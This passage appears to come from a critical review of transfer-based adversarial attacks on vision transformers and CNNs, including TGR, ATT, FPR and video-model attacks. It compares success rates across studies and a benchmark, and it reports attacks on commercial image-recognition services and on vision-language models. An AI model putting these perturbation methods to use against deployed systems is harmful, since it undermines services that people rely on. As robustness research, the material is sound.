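| ResNet-50, OPS | – | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.3 |
| ViT, PNA and PatchOut | 47.3 | 69.3 | 62.7 | 53.9 | – | 55.8 | 58.7 | 64.2 |

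Adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 with momentum fooled the other CNNs about 50 per cent of the time and the transformers only 23 per cent. Examples made on the ViT with PNA and PatchOut fooled the CNNs 58 per cent of the time on average and the other transformers 60 per cent.

Ren and colleagues' results suggest that the attack method did not cause this balance, even though the two surrogates were attacked in different ways. With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, the plain momentum attack fooled six CNNs 50 per cent of the time on average and six other transformers 52 per cent of the time. The dual attack with momentum raised these rates to 65 and 72 per cent, so it helped somewhat more against transformers.

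When the attack used momentum, CNNs were about equally easy to fool with examples from either family, while transformers were clearly harder to fool only when the examples came from a CNN. This agrees with the asymmetry that Mahmood and colleagues and Shao and colleagues reported in 2021. The asymmetry also made a ViT the better surrogate for an attacker who did not know the victim's architecture.

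It is less certain that examples made on ViTs fool both families about equally often, because errors on unaltered images affect the two families' results differently. In Shao and colleagues' tests, ResNet-18 and VGG-16 classified only about 70 and 72 per cent of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, compared with 82 per cent for Swin-S. Ren and colleagues used both CNNs as victims, so their random sample of images probably inflates the success rates against CNNs more than those against transformers. Wei and colleagues excluded such errors, and their momentum attack did 13.5 points better on ViTs than on CNNs. However, Wei and colleagues also used different victims, mostly Inception networks, so the choice of images may not fully explain the difference between the two studies.

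The choice of CNN surrogate matters too. When made on ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues' best attack fooled other CNNs between 83 and 100 per cent of the time but ViT-B/16 only 48.7 per cent. With Inception v4 as the surrogate, the rate on ViT-B/16 rose to 62.8 per cent, so results from ResNet-50 do not represent CNNs in general.

The OPS results show that much of the transformers' apparent resistance came from weak attacks. OPS raised the success rate on the plain ViT from 14.5 to 90.6 per cent with the same surrogate and the same limit on pixel changes. The transformers were still slightly harder to fool than the CNNs, but an attacker with only a CNN could fool each transformer more than 90 per cent of the time.

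### Do the two families use similar features?

Wei and colleagues conclude from the transfer of attacks between ViTs and CNNs that the features and built-in tendencies of the two families are "not as different as one might suspect". Transfer does show that the families share some weaknesses. But an attack counts as a success if it causes any wrong answer, and two models can fail on the same image for different reasons. For example, one may mistake a dog for a cat while the other mistakes it for a rug.

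Targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong answer in advance, are a better test. Wang and colleagues ran such attacks on ResNet-50 for 300 steps. The most successful was L2T, which searches for useful image transformations during the attack. It made the plain ViT give the chosen answer 41.5 per cent of the time, PiT 75.3, Swin 84.3, Visformer 93.6 and the three other CNNs between 79 and 89. A perturbation that only confused a model would almost never lead it to one chosen category out of 1,000. These examples must therefore contain features of that category that both CNNs and transformers recognise, which supports Wei and colleagues' conclusion more strongly than their own data do.

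Their data also contain evidence that the two architectures differ. BIM did better than a single-step attack on ViTs but worse on CNNs, apparently because the extra steps exploited weaknesses that transformers share mainly with one another. The success rate on ViTs was about 1.38 times the rate on CNNs under both the momentum attack and the dual attack, so the dual attack did not narrow the gap.

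The translation-invariant attack supports the same conclusion. It smooths the gradient so that the perturbation still works when the image shifts slightly. It raised success on CNNs from BIM's 14.2 per cent to 20.8 but lowered it on ViTs from 26.2 to 20.9, although the surrogates were the same. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the way CNNs treat shifted objects, which is not built into transformers. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found that perturbations made on ViTs line up with the borders of the patches, while those made on ResNets have no such regular structure.

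Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, argue that CNNs and ViTs rely on different parts of an image. They used Grad-CAM to find the regions that contributed most to ResNet-18's answers on 1,000 images, then replaced those regions with random noise. The accuracy of CNNs fell by up to 30 per cent, while that of ViTs fell by less than 10 per cent.

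This fits their argument, but it has another possible explanation. *MIMIR* cites research by Gu and colleagues in which ViTs were more robust than CNNs to naturally corrupted patches, because attention helped them to ignore the damage. The ViTs may therefore have relied on the same areas as ResNet-18 and simply been more robust to losing them. Covering the areas that matter most to a ViT would help to decide between the two explanations, because it should harm other ViTs more than CNNs if the two families rely on different areas.

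## Later attacks and the group's own follow-up

Most later attacks on ViTs keep PNA's idea that following the surrogate's full gradient produces a perturbation that suits only that model. They differ in which gradients they weaken, and some also alter the surrogate's calculations. Jiang and his colleagues, meanwhile, extended their method from images to video.

### Deleting or shrinking extreme gradients

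Zhang, Huang and colleagues introduced token gradient regularization (TGR) in the 2023 paper that reran PNA and PatchOut. TGR deletes extreme gradients throughout the network, whereas PNA deletes all the gradients of the attention weights and no others. A token is the vector that represents one patch inside the model. For each number in that vector, TGR finds the patches with the largest and smallest gradients and sets those gradients to zero.

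TGR also shrinks the gradients that remain, to a quarter of their size in the attention weights and the small networks between attention layers, and to three quarters in the queries, keys and values. It leaves the shortcut connections untouched, so the gradient that passes along them has more influence. The skip gradient method relies on the same effect. Shrinking the whole gradient equally would change nothing, because the attack uses only its sign.

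Zhang and colleagues argue that gradients become more uneven as they travel back from the output to the image, and that the extreme values are specific to the surrogate. In their test on 100 images with ViT-B/16, the average variance of the gradients under a momentum attack was 7.5 in the last four blocks and 70.9 in the first four. TGR reduced these figures to 1.7 and 6.6.

The table shows the average success rates, in per cent, that Ming and colleagues report on seven unseen ViTs. All the attacks include momentum. Variance tuning is an attack for CNNs that corrects each gradient using gradients from slightly altered copies of the image. Adaptive token tuning (ATT) is Ming and colleagues' own method, shown here without its replacement for PatchOut.

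| Surrogate | Skip gradient method | Variance tuning | PNA | TGR | ATT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 58.9 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 69.8 | 77.4 |
| PiT-B | 61.6 | 51.1 | 63.9 | 78.7 | 85.9 |
| CaiT-S/24 | 81.5 | 76.2 | 79.2 | 84.8 | 91.2 |
| Visformer-S | 37.3 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 67.0 |

The average gain of 8.8 points on ViTs that Zhang and colleagues report is TGR's lead over PNA. That lead ranged from 5.6 points with CaiT-S/24 to 14.8 with PiT-B. However, the skip gradient method beat PNA by 2.3 points with CaiT-S/24, and variance tuning was slightly ahead of PNA with Visformer-S. Against the best competing method for each surrogate, TGR's average lead is about 8.2 points, and its lead with CaiT-S/24 is only 3.3.

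Averaged over the four surrogates, PatchOut added about 4 points to PNA and 2 to TGR, so TGR's lead was smaller when both attacks used it.

TGR also works on CNNs, so weakening extreme gradients helps even in networks without attention. When Zhang and colleagues used it on a ResNet with 152 layers, the success rate against Inception v3 was 75.5 per cent, compared with 59.1 per cent with momentum. This is further evidence against treating attention gradients as a special case.

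Ming and colleagues object that the largest gradients may belong to features that matter to many models, so deleting them throws away useful information. ATT shrinks them instead. It multiplies the extreme gradients in layer $l$ by

$$\gamma+\lambda\left(1-\sqrt{V_l/V_{l+1}}\right),$$

where $V_l$ is the variance of the gradients in that layer and $V_{l+1}$ is the variance in the next layer towards the output. With their settings, $\gamma=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the adjustment is tiny. If the variance is four times as large as in the next layer, the multiplier is 0.49. Even if it is 100 times as large, the multiplier is 0.41. Most of ATT's advantage must therefore come from other parts of the method, such as the separate scaling factors for each type of module.

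Larger values of $\lambda$ made the variance smoother across layers but did not always improve transfer. This weakens Zhang and colleagues' explanation, since lower variance should help if variance is the main problem. Ming and colleagues acknowledge that the link between variance and transfer lacks theoretical support.

ATT also replaces PatchOut's random choice of patches. It estimates how much each patch contributes to the surrogate's output and tends to keep the important ones, leaving out few patches at first and more in later steps. This raised the success rate by about 3.5 points on average across ViTs and CNNs, compared with ATT using ordinary PatchOut.

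Ming and colleagues tuned ATT's scaling factors for each surrogate but left the earlier attacks at their original settings, which favours ATT in the comparison. Their figures for the earlier attacks also match Zhang and colleagues' to the decimal, so they do not independently confirm those results.

Another problem probably makes ATT look worse than it is. Ming and colleagues report that the complete ATT attack, including patch selection, beats the complete TGR attack by 4.9 points on ViTs. But their averages for ATT seem to exclude the surrogate, while those for TGR include it. If so, ATT's lead on unseen ViTs is closer to 8 points.

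### Changing the surrogate's calculations

PNA, TGR and ATT compute the surrogate's output normally and change only the gradients. Forward propagation refinement (FPR), the method of Ren and colleagues, changes the output as well. One half of it is attention map diversification, which randomises the attention weights. The other half, momentum token embedding, carries information over from earlier steps of the attack:

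$$\hat{E}_t=\eta\,\hat{E}_{t-1}+s\,E_t.$$

Here $E_t$ is a block's output at step $t$, and $\hat{E}_t$ is what it passes on. For the base ViT, $\eta$ is 0.3 and $s$ is 0.8, so at the second step each block passes on 0.8 times its current output plus 0.24 times its output from the first step. Ordinary momentum averages gradients over time, and this method does the same with the model's internal features.

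Ren and colleagues tested the two halves separately. Over 12 unseen models, half of them CNNs, momentum token embedding averaged 79.0 per cent, only about a point less than attention map diversification. Momentum token embedding doesn't randomise the attention weights or delete their gradients, yet it did about 10 points better than the dual attack. An attacker can therefore get most of the benefit without specifically targeting attention.

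The next table compares the complete methods, again in per cent. The averages cover 12 or 13 unseen models, and the dual attack includes momentum.

| Surrogate | Momentum | Dual attack | TGR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 50.9 | 68.8 | 76.9 | 84.3 |
| CaiT-S | 60.3 | 64.4 | 84.5 | 88.1 |
| PiT-T | 54.2 | 64.9 | 66.6 | 72.9 |
| DeiT-B | 72.2 | 76.4 | 87.2 | 90.2 |

FPR ranked first with every surrogate. The paper's text describes the 84.3 per cent figure as an average over six CNNs, but the average also includes six ViTs.

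The dual attack's gain over momentum ranged from about 4 points with CaiT-S and DeiT-B to 18 with ViT-B, the model that Jiang and colleagues had used to choose its settings. With CaiT-S, the attack fooled the surrogate itself only 88.2 per cent of the time, compared with 98.8 per cent for momentum, possibly because the default settings suit CaiT-S badly. Ren and colleagues kept those defaults for the dual attack but tuned FPR for each surrogate, including which blocks had their attention randomised, so some of FPR's lead may come from tuning.

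They also attacked two commercial image-recognition services whose models outsiders cannot inspect. FPR succeeded 86 per cent of the time against Baidu's service and 80 per cent against Aliyun's, more often than TGR did. This test is closer to a real attack than tests on published models, but it used only 50 images, so each rate is uncertain by about 10 points.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, go further in altering the surrogate. A ViT still classifies images well when some of its parts are missing, so they reason that an attacker can use the spare capacity to create many variants of the model. At each step, their attack chooses among several changes for each block:

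- It sets random attention scores to zero before the softmax.
- It swaps attention tables between heads, so that one head's weights combine another head's values.
- It adds some tokens from the original image to those from the altered one.
- It averages several copies of the small network that follows attention, each with different units switched off.

As it runs, the attack learns which changes raise the loss most in which blocks. It also adds trainable tokens that make the surrogate harder to fool, on the principle that a perturbation that fools a robust model is more likely to fool others. When the attacker trained these tokens once for all images, they helped only in large numbers. Using 10 tokens lowered average success from 54.1 to 21.9 per cent, while using 400 raised it to 69.8 per cent.

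Adding 400 tokens to the usual 197 makes each attention table about nine times as large, which takes much more computing. Attacks with the same number of steps can therefore need very different amounts of computing, and PNA needs no more than a plain momentum attack does.

With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, Liu and colleagues' full method averaged 86.9 per cent across eight models, including the surrogate. PGN came second with 77.8 per cent, while TGR scored 68.4 and FPR 65.6. They did not test the dual attack. PGN is a general attack that looks for perturbations whose effect stays strong when the image changes slightly, and it makes no use of the transformer's structure. It still beat TGR by more than 9 points, which shows that methods built for transformers are not necessarily the best choice when the surrogate is a transformer.

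Liu and colleagues also tried their images on LLaVA, Qwen, InternVL and DeepSeek, four vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They gave each model a list of 1,000 labels and asked it to pick the best one. Their method beat PGN by an average of only 2.2 points, a much smaller lead than on ordinary classifiers, although it led by 5.5 points on Qwen.

*ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) combines several surrogates and augments each of them first, which is another way to keep a perturbation from depending on one model.

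### The attacks under one protocol

These studies used different images, victim models and settings, so their results don't show which attack is best. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests all five attacks with a ViT as the surrogate. It covers eight ordinary classifiers, including the surrogate, and five defences, such as adversarial training and networks designed to remove the perturbation. The overall average in the table includes the surrogate, but the last two columns exclude it.

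| Attack | Overall average (%) | Seven unseen classifiers (%) | Five defences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual attack | 53.6 | 58.8 | 37.9 |
| TGR | 61.7 | 68.8 | 44.3 |
| ATT | 63.9 | 72.2 | 45.0 |
| FPR | 62.1 | 69.3 | 44.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | 75.6 | 85.0 | 57.7 |

All four later methods beat the dual attack. TGR led by 10 points on the unseen classifiers, a larger margin than Zhang and colleagues had found with ViT-B/16.

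FPR led TGR by 7.4 points in Ren and colleagues' tests with ViT-B but by only 0.4 in the benchmark's overall average. In the benchmark, FPR did about 4 points better than TGR on the CNNs and about 4 points worse on the unseen transformers, although in its own paper it beat TGR on every victim. Liu and colleagues found FPR slightly behind TGR. Neither test reproduced the original lead, possibly because FPR depends on several settings that suit a particular version of the surrogate.

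ATT's lead over TGR is smaller in the benchmark, mainly on CNNs. With ViT-B/16, Ming and colleagues had found that ATT led by about 7 points on both transformers and CNNs. In the benchmark, it led by 6.4 points on the unseen transformers and 1.1 on the CNNs.

In the benchmark, Liu and colleagues' method scored 86.8 per cent on the same eight classifiers, almost the same as in their own paper. The other methods scored higher than before, which cut its lead over TGR from 18.5 to 14.1 percentage points. It is still clearly the strongest of the five, but the benchmark fixes the number of steps and not the computing time, so an attacker with little computing power might choose another method.

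The dual attack ranks eighth among the benchmark's ten attacks designed for transformers. Naseer and colleagues' self-ensemble with token refinement, which Jiang and colleagues had criticised as impractical, scored one point higher, though it used a different, specially trained surrogate. OPS, which used the CNN ResNet-50 as its surrogate, averaged 91.2 per cent, well above the best of the ten.

### From images to video

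*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Image and Video Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extended the 2022 paper for *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing*. Larry Davis joined the original six authors. The extension adds targeted attacks, which the first paper lacked, and tests on video transformers with Kinetics-400, a collection of clips showing 400 kinds of human action.

A video transformer divides a clip into cubes, each covering a small area of the picture over several frames. The video version of PatchOut, called CubeOut, attacks a random subset of these cubes at each step. PNA needs no such change, because video transformers also have attention weights.

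The extension also gives a different reason for using PNA, which is that it makes the gradient calculation more linear. If the attention weights are constant, a head's output is a fixed weighted sum of the values, so doubling every value doubles the output. Work on CNNs lends this idea some support. Linear backpropagation, an attack that ignores some of a CNN's non-linear steps when computing gradients, raised the average success rate from 38.3 to 46.6 per cent in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. But linearity can't fully explain good transfer from ViTs, because TGR keeps many of the attention gradients that PNA deletes and transfers better.

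Members of the group had also attacked video models by computing perturbations on copies of a clip shifted in time (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*). This makes the attack depend less on the exact points in a clip where the surrogate relies most on movement, much as the translation-invariant attack makes a perturbation less sensitive to position.

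*Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos* (2021), which the group presented at the CVPR conference in 2022, dispenses with a video surrogate altogether. The attack takes a classifier trained on ImageNet and perturbs each frame separately. For frame $i$, it solves

$$\min_{\delta_i}\;\frac{\phi(x_i+\delta_i)\cdot\phi(x_i)}{\|\phi(x_i+\delta_i)\|\,\|\phi(x_i)\|},$$

where $\phi$ stands for the features in one of the classifier's intermediate layers. The fraction is the cosine similarity between the features of the altered and original frames. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The attacker needs neither the correct label nor any information about how the video model treats movement, and simply puts the altered frames back together as a clip.

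On Kinetics-400, the attack fooled unseen video models 77.88 per cent of the time on average. It works because image and video models have similar intermediate features, so damaging these features in one kind of model often damages them in the other. The 2022 paper found that models with different architectures share weaknesses, and this result extends that finding to models for different tasks. However, the attack is untargeted, so it cannot show that image and video models make the same mistakes.

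Other researchers have since built on these video attacks. *Temporal Consistency Constrained Transferable Adversarial Attacks with Background Mixup for Action Recognition* (2025) mixes background frames into a clip while computing the perturbation and favours similar backgrounds for neighbouring frames.
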